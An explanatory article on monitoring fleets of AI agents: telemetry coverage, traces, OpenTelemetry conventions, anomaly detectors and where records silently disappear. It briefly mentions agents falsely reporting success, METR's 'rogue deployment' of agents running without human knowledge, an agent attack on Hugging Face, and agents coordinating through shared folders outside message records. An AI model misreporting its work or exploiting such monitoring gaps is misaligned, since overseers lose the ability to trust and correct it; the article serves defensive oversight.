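# Observability of AI agent fleets: status reports, missing records and how to check that every agent was recorded

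## What does it mean to have a complete record of an agent fleet?

Observability of AI agent fleets is the practice of working out from recorded data what many AI agents did. An organisation that runs hundreds or thousands of agents at once cannot watch each one work, so its staff rely on records that the agents' software produces. They mostly read only status reports, which a program or another agent compiles from those records. A status report can summarise only the records that arrived, so if forty agents sent nothing, the report may look the same as if they had never run.

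The record of a fleet is complete when everything that happened has a usable entry. Checking this requires a unit to count and the total number of those units, both of which must come from outside the records.

### Agents, runs and fleets

An AI agent combines a language model with tools, such as a command line or an email account, and uses them over many steps to pursue a goal. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) combines elements of several. The model only produces text. A program called the harness carries out the model's requests and returns the results. The harness also records what happened, as *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stresses, so most records of agents come from the same software that runs them.

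An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, from launch to termination. For example, a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a failing test starts one run. The run's transcript records, in order, the inputs, the model's reasoning (if the operator keeps it), the tool calls and their results. An agent may also launch a sub-agent to do part of the job, such as searching a large code base. The sub-agent's execution is also a run, though many tools store its record inside the parent's.

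A fleet is all the runs that one operator is responsible for, whether or not the operator has a list of them. If a forgotten scheduled job starts an agent every night, those runs belong to the fleet.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry is the data that running software sends out about itself. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for this data, distinguishes logs, which record events; metrics, which are measurements taken at runtime; and traces, which follow a request through an application. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, produces all three.

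- **Log:** when a tool finishes, Claude Code emits an event called `tool_result`. It might show that the command-line tool ran for 4,200 milliseconds and succeeded.
- **Metric:** one counter goes up at the start of each session. Others add up cost and tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A high token count tells the operator that agents were busy and very little about what they were doing.
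- **Trace:** a user's request opens a span, the record of one timed step. Beneath it sit further spans for each call to the model and each use of a tool. A sub-agent's spans nest under the tool span of the agent that launched it, so the whole chain of delegation appears as one trace. Anyone who counts traces will therefore undercount agents.

A trace usually records less than a transcript. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent System Operations* that agent traces need to include the inputs and outputs of each step, because a model generates them anew each time and they differ between executions. Claude Code omits most of this content by default, for privacy, and exports mainly names, durations and counts.

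Developers must write code that emits this data (OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* calls this instrumenting the application), and operators must then turn that code on. Claude Code, for example, exports no telemetry to an operator's systems until someone enables the export and chooses a destination.

### Four questions about a run

When an operator claims to monitor its agents, the claim may answer any of four separate questions.

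The first is whether the operator knows that the agent exists. An operator who does not know will not notice that the agent's records are missing. An employee may have started the agent on a laptop without telling anyone. More worryingly, it may be part of what METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

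A known agent may still produce no records. With Claude Code, this can happen to a whole category of runs at once. An administrator can turn on telemetry through central settings that reach developers' machines and most cloud sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, those settings do not reach sessions that people start by tagging Claude in a shared channel, so the administrator has to configure those sessions separately. An administrator who missed this exception would still see a steady flow of data from the other sessions.

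The records then have to reach the server and stay there until someone needs them. If the server is unreachable, the agent can keep running while its records are lost, and a retention rule can delete records too early.

A fleet's records can be complete without anyone or anything having reviewed them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, treat logging, automated detection and human review as separate burdens. Their example is a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Software may flag a possible compliance violation, but a person with the right expertise still has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement. Review becomes harder as the volume of records grows. The investigators of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They delegated much of the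 analysis to AI agents, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes as often unreliable.

Reviewers can also look for the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that should keep a patient's old appointment until it has confirmed a new one. Instead, it cancels the old one first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, so a check for errors in the log misses the failure even though all the records are present. A team can also read every transcript it has carefully and learn nothing about the runs that left none.

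### Coverage as a product

Coverage is the share of runs, or of actions, that has a usable record. For runs, the first three questions break down into four stages. The operator must have registered the run, someone must have instrumented it, its records must have reached the collecting system, and they must still be there in readable form. Overall coverage is the product of the shares that pass each stage:

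coverage = P(registered) × P(instrumented | registered) × P(delivered | instrumented) × P(readable | delivered)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all earlier stages. Suppose 98% of runs are on the operator's list, 97% of those are instrumented, 99% of those deliver their records, and 99.5% of the delivered records remain readable.

| Stage | Share passing | Runs left out of 1,000 | Runs lost at this stage |
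|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 98% | 980.0 | 20.0 |
| Instrumented | 97% | 950.6 | 29.4 |
| Delivered | 99% | 941.1 | 9.5 |
| Retained and readable | 99.5% | 936.4 | 4.7 |

Multiplying the rates for the four stages gives 93.6%, so about 64 runs in 1,000 have no usable record, even though no stage falls below 97%. If a different team looks after each stage, all four teams can accurately report good figures.

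The calculation works even if the stages are not independent, as long as each share comes from the runs that passed the previous stage. A delivery rate from a few test agents on a reliable office network is weak evidence of the rate for agents in a crowded data centre.

The percentage also depends on which runs the operator counts. An operator that starts from its own list counts 980 runs and gets 95.5%. The numerator is still 936, but the denominator leaves out the 20 unregistered runs, so the figure is higher only because the operator doesn't know about them. Some of those runs may still be sending data, since an agent can inherit its telemetry settings from the machine it runs on. The operator then holds records that match no entry on its list, and looking for such records can help it find unregistered runs.

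A record of 93.6% of runs is probably good enough for estimating the average cost of a run, but it is poor for establishing that something rare did not happen. If reviewers read all 936 recorded runs and correctly find a serious fault in 9 of them, the full 1,000 contain between 9 and 73 faulty runs, because any of the 64 missing runs might be faulty. If the losses were random, the best guess would be about 10, but there is little reason to expect random losses. For instance, when someone kills a Claude Code process, the telemetry still waiting in its buffer is lost, according to Anthropic's guide for developers. Runs that end abruptly are thus more likely to lack their last entries, and those are often the runs an investigator would most like to read.

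### Covering runs and covering actions

The counts so far cover only runs, but an operator may have a file for every run and still lack records of many actions taken in them. Coverage of actions can also be much lower than coverage of runs if the missing runs are long, because 64 runs that lasted all night may include more tool calls than several hundred short ones.

Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, as released and kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent accepts one call per turn. When the model sent several calls together, or a call with an argument that the harness did not accept, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection, so all 19 records looked complete.

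Because the harness refused these calls, an auditor who cares only about effects on the outside world might reasonably say that no action is missing, but one who wants to know what the agent attempted would disagree. So a figure for action coverage means little until someone has said which actions count.

A record may include an action but omit the details needed to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two measures. Action Coverage Rate is the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record, and Record Fidelity is the fraction of required fields that can be recovered for each recorded action. A log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the returned data scores well on the first measure and badly on the second. Similarly, telemetry that holds only tool names and durations may account for every call and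 still leave an investigator unable to reconstruct any of them.

### Completeness and integrity

A record is complete if nothing is missing from it. Completeness is different from integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them. Vendors and operators often offer evidence of integrity when asked about completeness, perhaps because integrity is much easier to demonstrate.

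Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) takes this distinction from the international auditing standard ISA 315 and applies it to a hypothetical case. A firm's agent keeps a cryptographically signed log, and the signature is valid. The log lists three emails with attachments sent to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four such emails from the agent's account, so the log is missing at least one.

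The valid signature doesn't explain the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Comparing the two records shows that they disagree, but not who sent the email.

An unaltered record can also be false. Dai and colleagues modified the coding harness aider so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness sealed its records with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes can be detected. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

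### Why the total has to come from elsewhere

An agent that did nothing and an agent whose records were lost look the same to an operator, because neither has any entries. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes this problem for agents that look after computer systems and read those systems' telemetry. An absence of errors may reflect healthy operation or a blind spot. He and Yu's design uses signatures and unbroken sequence numbers to show that nobody altered or removed accepted records in transit, but they state that this cannot reveal activity that no instrument observed. Nian and colleagues find the same ambiguity inside a single run, where a missing approval step may mean that no approval took place or that nobody recorded it. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but they leave the measurement problem open.

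Zhao and colleagues give a short proof of this difficulty using two possible histories of the same month. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Every email had permission" is false in the second history, and "some email lacked permission" is false in the first. The only safe verdict is that no one can settle the question from the log alone, however carefully they read it.

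Coverage is the fraction of runs that have records, and the telemetry system supplies only the numerator. If it has records of 936 runs, that count would be the same whether the fleet made 936 runs or 1,000.

Records sometimes partly show how many entries there should be. Claude Code numbers the events in each process from zero so that they can be sorted, and a jump from 40 to 42 would suggest that an event was lost. But losing the last ten events leaves no gap in the numbering, and a process that never reported has no numbers to check.

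For the fleet as a whole, the expected total has to come from a source that counts independently, such as the scheduler that launches the runs, the model provider's billing ledger or a gateway that outgoing messages must pass through. Dai and colleagues chose their counting points on this principle, because a harness has to call the model and act on its environment regardless of what it records, and both can be observed from outside the harness.

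An outside total also has limited coverage. A scheduler records only the runs it started, so it misses an agent on an employee's laptop. A billing ledger covers one provider's accounts. To support the common claim that an operator logs every external action, Zhao and colleagues ask for a match in both directions between the agent's log and an independent record that every relevant action must reach. They note that even this match cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

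## How does watching each agent differ from watching the whole fleet?

Watching one agent means reconstructing a single run step by step, usually from its trace. To watch a fleet, operators count and compare many runs, usually without opening any of them. They can use a trace to find out why one customer's refund failed, but they need a count over many runs to see that refunds have failed more often since yesterday's update.

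Missing records are also harder to notice at the fleet level. A trace that has lost a step often has a visible gap, but the fleet's failure rate shows no sign that it leaves out agents that didn't report.

### Following one run

Software builds a trace in five steps:

1. When a request arrives, the tracing library creates a random trace identifier and opens the first span, called the root.
2. Each later step, such as a model call or a tool call, opens its own span. The new span gets its own identifier, a copy of the trace identifier, and the identifier of the span that started it (its parent).
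3. Within one program, the library keeps these identifiers in memory and adds them automatically. When work moves to a sub-agent in another process, the caller's software has to send them along, which engineers call context propagation. In W3C Trace Context, a common web standard, they travel in a request header named `traceparent`.
4. The sub-agent's software reads the header and makes the caller's span the parent of its own first span.
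5. Every process sends its finished spans to the collecting server, in any order. The server groups the spans that share a trace identifier and attaches each one to its parent, which restores the tree.

Wang and colleagues describe a refund service that shows what the tree is good for. A planning agent hands work to a policy agent and then to a tool agent. The policy agent approves the refund, but its output format has changed, and it now calls a field `reason` where the refund system expects `refund_reason_code`. The tool agent's request then fails. With made-up identifiers, the trace would look roughly like this:

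| Span | Parent | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | none | `invoke_agent` (planning agent) | Failed |
| 02 | 01 | `invoke_agent` (policy agent) | Succeeded, with the wrong field name in its output |
| 03 | 02 | `chat` (model call) | Succeeded |
| 04 | 01 | `invoke_agent` (tool agent) | Failed |
| 05 | 04 | `execute_tool` (refund system) | Rejected because a required field is missing |

The error appears in span 05, but the fault began in span 02. An engineer can follow the parent spans from 05 up to 01 and then look down the other branch, if someone chose to record what the policy agent sent.

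Some questions can be answered from timings alone. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives the example of an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The lengths of the spans show whether the model, a slow tool or repeated retries took up the time.

A trace can show no errors even when the run went wrong, as with the log of the scheduling agent that cancelled an appointment too early. Wang and colleagues give the example of an expenses agent that pays for a sightseeing tour as a conference activity.

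The parent identifiers reveal only some missing spans. If span 04 never arrives, the gap is visible because span 05 still refers to it. But nothing refers to span 05, so if it never arrives, the tool agent seems to have failed without calling anything. A run that loses all its spans leaves no tree unless another agent started it and recorded the call.

### When the identifier is not passed on

Suppose the planning agent's software does not send the identifiers to the tool agent. Without them, the tool agent's library creates a new trace identifier, and spans 04 and 05 become a separate trace. The first trace shows a request that failed even though its only visible sub-agent succeeded. The second shows a rejected refund, but not who requested it or where the bad field came from.

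When one failed refund is split across two traces, it counts as two failed traces, even though every span arrived and coverage has not fallen. AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, lists such disconnected fragments among the common problems of teams that have already adopted tracing.

In IBM's ITOps Observability Studio, engineers ask for a dashboard in plain language, and an orchestrating agent passes the request to specialised agents that write queries, match data formats and draw charts. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) reports that each agent writes its model and tool calls to its own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent that handled it. The agents exchange tasks through A2A, an open protocol for communication between agents, and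 the paper notes that passing the trace context over A2A would let engineers follow a request directly.

If the logs share no identifier, joining them means matching entries by time and content. That is easy when the system handles one request at a time. But if two engineers ask for similar cost charts in the same second, each log has two nearly identical entries, and it may be impossible to tell which belong together.

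Joining logs also cannot supply a missing one. Siddharth and colleagues name five agents that load the tracing library at start-up, but the system has six. The sixth generates descriptions of new data sources, and the paper's example of a cost analysis uses it in an early step. If that list is complete, an engineer who joined all five logs would know about the sixth agent's work only from what the other agents recorded.

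### Shared names for agent telemetry

Identifiers link the records within one trace. To compare traces from different kinds of agent software, developers also have to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define such names, including the three in the table above.

On an `invoke_agent` span, only the operation type and model provider are always required. Developers should add the agent's name, version and conversation identifier when available, and spans include message text only if someone opts in. A span can therefore follow the conventions without showing which version of which agent produced it, and an operator can't calculate failure rates by version from such spans.

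The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry as a whole is mature, and in May CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) described it as ready for widespread production use, but the part that covers generative AI still has the status "Development". The project moved this part to a separate repository in June 2026, according to Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, and Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. On 8 October the security writer Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, described the conventions as not yet stable.

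Field names change between versions of the OpenTelemetry conventions, which can make counts of agents wrong. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to a history of the conventions by the database vendor Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry asks developers of older instrumentation to keep the old names as the default, so one fleet can easily contain both. A dashboard that filters on one name then omits the agents that use the other. Fngi warns that this happens without an error and recommends converting all names to one form on export and regularly checking how much of the data the dashboard covers.

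Version 1.41 later helped with completeness by separating calls to a remote agent from agent runs inside the same program. The caller's span is evidence that someone called the remote agent, even if that agent sends nothing. If both sides send spans, a careless count of `invoke_agent` spans may include the same run twice.

Each new agent framework also needs its own instrumentation, which developers have to maintain as the framework changes. This work is slow, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial meant to speed it up, in which agents write much of the code and engineers review it.

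### Detecting unusual runs

Several agents often work together on one task, and a fault may lie in what they pass to one another. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring system for such groups with three layers. The first logs each agent's start and finish, every model call and every tool use. The second looks for unusual runs, and the third uses two agents to classify each suspected failure and identify the agent that caused it.

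The second layer uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and then reconstruct it. One learns from measurements such as duration and token count, another from the text that the agents' models produce, and a third combines the two. All three train only on normal runs, so they reconstruct a run badly when it differs from those, and a large error triggers an alert.

For each application, the researchers generated more than 2,000 normal runs, then tested the detector on 200 runs, half of them faulty. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to judge each agent's input and output. The table shows the share of runs that each method classified correctly.

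| Fault | Combined detector | GPT-4o as judge | Normal runs that the detector wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 76.5% | 57.4% | 11.6% |
| Bias | 66.4% | 90.7% | 32.6% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 80.2% | 70.5% | 23.8% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94.1% | 54.7% | 6.0% |
| False documents in the agents' database | 47.7% | 79.7% | 65.4% |

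Across all the tests, the combined detector was right 75.0% of the time and took 0.057 seconds per decision, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest method that used a language model. Its accuracy varied widely between tests. On poisoned databases it was right slightly less than half the time, while the text-based autoencoder alone scored 71.5%. This kind of attack changes what the agents write far more than how long they take.

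The test set also makes the detector look more useful for a fleet than it would be. The detector wrongly flagged 26.7% of normal runs and caught 76.8% of faulty ones. If a fleet made 1,000 runs in a day and 10 were faulty, the detector would flag about 8 faulty runs and 264 normal ones, so about 97% of its alerts would be false. The classifying agent in the third layer cut false alarms by roughly 60%, which would still leave more than 100 a day. An operator could require a larger reconstruction error before raising an alert, but would then miss more faults.

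Solomon and colleagues say that the detector needs retraining after some changes, such as replacing a tool. They did not test it on lost records. This kind of detector scores the logs it receives, so an application that sends no log gets no score.

### Testing with deliberate faults

Researchers can also learn how faults spread by causing them deliberately. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that wraps an existing group of agents and traces it with OpenTelemetry. The tool opens a span for the whole session, each phase of the work and each agent's turn. Within these spans, it records model calls, tool calls, and the sending and receiving of every message between agents. It can also put the trace context inside a message and restore that context when the message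 is received.

The same tool can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a model call time out, or garble a tool's result. It marks the affected span so that an engineer can compare the faulty run with a normal one step by step.

To test it, the researchers delayed a single step by one second and measured how much longer the whole run took. They call the ratio of added run time to delay "amplification", so a value of 1 means that the one-second delay made the run one second longer. They ran each of 30 programming tasks five times per condition, first on a two-agent demonstration and then on ChatDev, a larger system in which agents play the roles in a software company.

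| System | Delayed step | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration | Message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small local delay can cascade through many later steps in a system like ChatDev. That may be right, but the figures need careful interpretation. Delaying a message did more harm in ChatDev than delaying a model call when measured by the mean, but less when measured by the median, so a few very slow runs probably account for much of the mean. Agents also take different paths each time they attempt a task, so two ChatDev runs can differ by a minute for reasons unrelated to the delay. Dividing that minute by a one-second delay would still give an amplification of 60. The paired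 traces are more informative here than the ratio because they show which steps took the extra time.

The separate spans for sending and receiving help operators find missing records. If a message has a sending span but no receiving span, either the message was lost or the receiver didn't record it. An operator could drop messages on purpose to test whether the monitoring raises an alert, although the published experiments cover only delays.

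### Counting across many runs

Fleet-wide monitoring starts with counts, such as how many runs started, finished and failed in the last hour. Rates divide one count by another. Percentiles describe quantities like duration. If the 95th percentile is six minutes, one run in twenty takes longer than that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* name several such measurements, including how long a model operation takes and how soon the first part of the response arrives.

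Grouping these figures makes them useful for finding causes. In the refund example, the changed output format would break every refund that the new version of the policy agent handles. An engineer who opens one trace can find the cause but cannot tell whether it affected one customer or three hundred. A table of failures by agent version would show the scale. Grouping failures by model, tool or kind of task works the same way for faults limited to one of those.

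Small groups produce many false alerts, though. If 2% of runs normally fail, a group of 50 runs should have about one failure, but by chance it will have three or more about 8% of the time. An operator who watches 40 such groups and sets the alert at three failures can expect around three false alerts in each count.

Operators decide what is unusual by comparing current figures with a baseline from earlier runs. AWS recommends a separate baseline for each agent and warns against leaving it fixed, because agents change for good reasons and the alerts soon become meaningless. But if operators update the baseline often, a slow deterioration can become part of it and go unnoticed. Similarly, if the fleet loses 1% of its reporting agents every week and the baseline updates weekly, the loss won't look unusual in any single week.

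Unusual contact between agents is also easier to find at the fleet level. Suppose 40 coding agents on unrelated tasks each write one short file to the same shared folder. In any single trace, the write looks like one harmless tool call among hundreds, but the folder would be near the top of a list ranked by how many different runs wrote to each folder. When agents message each other openly, a tool like llmmas-otel records the sender and receiver of each message, so an operator can look for pairs that have no reason to communicate. These records miss agents that communicate by leaving notes in a folder, so the operator also has to count tool calls by destination.

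### Failure rates when some agents are silent

Most dashboards calculate rates from only the runs that reported, so the failure rate can fall even when more runs fail. Suppose that on Monday all 1,000 runs report and 40 fail, a rate of 4.0%. On Tuesday, a faulty update makes 30 of the 1,000 runs crash before they send anything. Of the 970 that report, 19 fail, so the dashboard shows 2.0%, although 49 runs failed in total.

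An operator who knows how many runs to expect can work out how wrong the rate might be. Let *r* be the share of expected runs that reported, and *f* the share of those that failed. The known failures are then *rf* of all expected runs. The silent runs are the remaining 1 − *r*. If none of them failed, the true failure share is *rf*, and if all of them failed, it is *rf* + (1 − *r*). The true share *F* must therefore satisfy:

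*rf* ≤ *F* ≤ *rf* + (1 − *r*)

If 95% of runs report and 2% of those fail, the fleet's failure rate is at least 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%. It could be as high as 6.9% if the 5% that didn't report all failed. For 1,000 runs, that means 19 known failures and 50 unknown results.

The range is always 1 − *r* wide, so reading the reports that did arrive more carefully will not narrow it, and neither will using a larger fleet with the same share of silent runs.

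The upper bound assumes that every silent run failed, which is unlikely, so an operator who knows something about the silent runs should use it. If silent runs fail at the same 2% rate as the others, the true share of failed runs is 2.0%. If half of them fail, perhaps because crashing stopped them from reporting, it is 4.4%. If the operator checks 20 of the 50 silent runs by other means and finds that all 20 finished properly, the upper bound falls to 4.9%. Anyone who publishes only the 2.0% figure is assuming that silent runs fail no more often than the rest, and should make that assumption clear to readers.

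Silent runs also tend to cluster. The table splits the same fleet between an old version of an agent and a new one.

| | Expected | Reporting | Missing | Known failures | Rate among reporting runs | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900 | 890 | 10 | 18 | 2.0% | 2.0% to 3.1% |
| New version | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.0% to 41.0% |
| Fleet | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 19 | 2.0% | 1.9% to 6.9% |

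The "missing" column shows that 40% of the new version's runs sent nothing, which is a reason to stop the rollout and investigate, even though the new version looks slightly better than the old one among runs that reported. To build this table, the operator needs the version of every expected run. This has to come from the scheduler or another source outside the telemetry, because a run that sent nothing has no version in the telemetry.

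Missing runs affect some percentiles more than others. With 50 of 1,000 runs missing, the true median duration must lie between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the reporting runs, which is usually a narrow range. Dashboards often display the 99th percentile because it describes the worst cases, but the reporting runs may set no upper limit on its true value. That value is the duration of the 990th shortest run, which is among the missing runs if those are the longest.

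A status report should show the expected, reporting and missing counts beside every rate. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a reported 2.0% could be as high as 2.1% or as high as 6.9%. The report should also name the source of the expected count, since a list that omits some runs makes the bounds on the rate too narrow. Runs still in progress need a separate column. Otherwise every long task would count as missing, and staff would soon ignore the missing count. Telling a slow agent from a dead one usually requires another signal, such as a heartbeat.

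### Status reports that agents write

A program compiles a status report by adding up fields in the records. Increasingly, an orchestrating agent writes the report instead, using the messages its sub-agents send when they finish. The agent's report is easier to read, but it introduces errors that a program's counts do not have.

A sub-agent may say that it finished when it did not. Wang and colleagues list stopping too early as a common failure of agent systems, and note that a coding agent can complete a build whose output is still full of bugs. If the orchestrator accepts the sub-agent's claim, it reports the claim as fact in its summary, and agents or managers further up have even less information to question it.

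Retries make this worse. Suppose that at each attempt 80% of sub-agents finish their task, 15% report failure and 5% wrongly report success. The orchestrator retries the reported failures until every task has a report of success. Only about 94% of the tasks are actually done, because the orchestrator doesn't retry those wrongly reported as successful. If the tasks that need several attempts are also the hardest, the true figure is probably lower.

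An orchestrator could read its sub-agents' replies critically, but the LumiMAS experiments give some reason to doubt that this would catch most errors. When GPT-4o judged agents' inputs and outputs, it caught only 21% of the runs that contained hallucinations, and a version with web search and other tools caught 28%. Newer models would probably do better, and an orchestrator's job differs somewhat from a judge's. Still, a fluent but false reply is hard to recognise from its text alone. METR's investigators had a related problem in 2026, when the AI agents that helped them read transcripts were often unreliable. The LumiMAS detector does not solve this problem either, because its designers did not focus on cases where agents fail to check whether a task is complete.

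An accurate report of the final result can hide mistakes made along the way. Wang and colleagues tested this on 96 runs of tasks such as updating an order, and planted a mistake in 72 of them. Some mistakes had permanent effects. For example, an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it later, but the audit record of the change remained. When the agent could repair its work at the end, 99% of runs reached the correct final state, but only 50% avoided unsafe operations. An orchestrator that checked only the final state could therefore honestly report almost complete success. Monitoring each step and interrupting the agent when something looked wrong raised the share of runs without unsafe operations to 87.5%.

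Length is also a problem, because an orchestrator with 40 sub-agents may have to summarise 40 long replies. Wang and colleagues note that many agent frameworks discard older text when the model's input grows too long, and that models often make poor use of material in the middle of a long input. The summary may then cover 37 agents and omit the other three. It could say that all agents finished, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording that three were missing.

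Defenders of such summaries can reply that nobody will read 40 transcripts, and that a summary is valuable if each claim links to a record. "The tests passed" would link to the span in which the test program ran, and "the customer received a refund" would link to the refund system's response. A reader can then check a sample of the claims instead of trusting or rejecting the whole report. If 5% of the claims are false, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim.

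This seems right, though incomplete, and it changes what the orchestrator has to produce. A link to the sub-agent's own message shows only that the sub-agent made the claim. The link has to lead to the tool call or the outside system's response, and the telemetry must include enough content to check the claim, which many default settings do not. The reader should also choose which claims to check, since an agent that picks its own examples may pick favorable ones.

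Links cannot help with an agent that the summary never mentions, because there is no claim to follow. An ordinary program should therefore count the expected, reporting and missing agents from the harness's list of launched sub-agents, and the orchestrator should write its summary around those counts. If the harness launched 40 sub-agents and the summary covers only 37, the reader then knows to ask about the other three.

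## Where do records disappear without an error message?

A record passes through several programs between the agent and the analyst, and each of them can discard it while the agent keeps working. The coverage calculation simplified this by treating delivery as a single stage with a single rate. Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite, and the call takes 40 seconds. When the call ends, the tracing library puts its span in a queue inside the agent's own process. A background task sends the queued spans to a collector, a separate program that receives telemetry from many processes and forwards it to a database. Days later, an analyst runs a query that should return the span.

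| Where | How the record is lost | What an operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | Nobody instrumented the tool call | Nothing |
| Agent's process | The process dies before it sends its queue | A trace with no root span, or no trace |
| Queue | The queue fills up and the library drops spans | A queue-size metric stuck at its limit |
| Collector | The collector runs short of memory and refuses data | A count of refused spans |
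| Retries | The server stays unreachable until the sender gives up | A count of failed sends |
| Payload | The server rejects a batch, or the library cuts a record short | A count of invalid data, or a line in a local log |
| Schema | A name or format changes, and queries no longer match the record | A sudden fall in one group's numbers |
| Query | The record arrives after the report has run | A different answer when someone reruns the query |
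| Retention | The database deletes the record before anyone asks for it | An oldest entry that is too recent |

Most of these losses leave some sign, but it is often a counter that nobody has put on a dashboard or a log line on a machine that no longer exists.

### Inside the agent's process

A tool call that nobody instrumented leaves no record, and vendors' lists of what they record don't reliably reveal such gaps. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that Microsoft's tool for building agents wrote no audit record of some documented changes to agents' settings, and that two of the four missing record types became unreliable again after Microsoft had fixed them. Vendors also add some records late. Microsoft (2025) began logging administrators' management of Copilot agents, such as deploying or updating one, in its main audit log only in late October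 2025. A search of that log for earlier changes will find nothing, even if an administrator made them.

Instrumented code can still lose its records if the process dies. Under OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification, a span enters the export queue only after its step ends. If the process dies 30 seconds into the 40-second test run, the spans for the test run, the agent and the whole session are still open, so none of them is in the queue. The collector may already have the spans for earlier steps, but it will never receive the session's span, which is the root span. A dashboard that counts runs by their root spans will therefore omit the crashed run, even from its count of failures.

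Finished spans still waiting in the queue are also lost when the process ends. The library normally sends at least every five seconds, so a process that finishes 20 spans a second can lose about 100 of them this way. Developers can choose a simpler mode that sends each span as soon as it ends, but this adds a network call per span and doesn't save spans that are still open. They can also tell the library to send everything before the program exits, which works for an orderly exit but not when the operating system kills the process outright, because the instruction never runs. Some cloud platforms suspend a process as soon as it has answered a request, and the specification lists this as a case in which developers should force the library to send.

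### How the queue overflows

OpenTelemetry's batch processor, the part of the library that manages the queue, has four default limits.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum queue size | 2,048 spans | The processor drops spans once the queue is this long |
| Maximum batch size | 512 spans | A queue this long triggers an export |
| Scheduled delay | 5 seconds | The longest normal wait between exports |
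| Export timeout | 30 seconds | The processor cancels an export that takes longer |

The processor starts exporting a new batch when the queue holds 512 spans or the delay has passed, but only if the previous export call has returned. A call that hangs therefore blocks all the spans still in the queue.

Suppose the exporter has stalled, the queue is empty, and the agents in the process finish 5,000 spans in a burst. The queue holds 2,048 of them and the processor drops the other 2,952, or 59%. The agents get no error, because the library is designed not to delay the program it measures.

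If the exporter instead stalls on the first batch of the burst, that batch has already left the queue, so the queue has room for 512 more spans and the processor initially drops only 2,440. But the specification requires the processor to discard a batch whose export fails, so if the stalled call times out, the total number of lost spans is again 2,952.

The specification does not state which spans the processor should drop. If it drops the newest, the record breaks off in the middle of the burst. If it drops the oldest, the record starts too late, which is much worse for an investigator who wants to know what set off the burst.

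A queue can also overflow when there is no burst and every export succeeds. If each export takes *d* seconds, at most 512/*d* spans can leave per second, so a slow server that takes 2 seconds per export limits the rate to 256. A single agent probably produces a few spans a second, since it spends most of its time waiting for the model. But a process that hosts 200 agents, each finishing two spans a second, adds 400 a second. The queue then grows by 144 spans a second and fills in about 14 seconds, after which the processor drops 36% of spans.

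OpenTelemetry defines a metric for the number of spans in the queue, `otel.sdk.processor.span.queue.size`, though its status is still "Development". In the burst example, it would rise to 2,048 and stay there, which shows that the queue was full but not how many spans the processor dropped. To find that number, the developer has to count the spans that ended and subtract those that the library exported or still holds.

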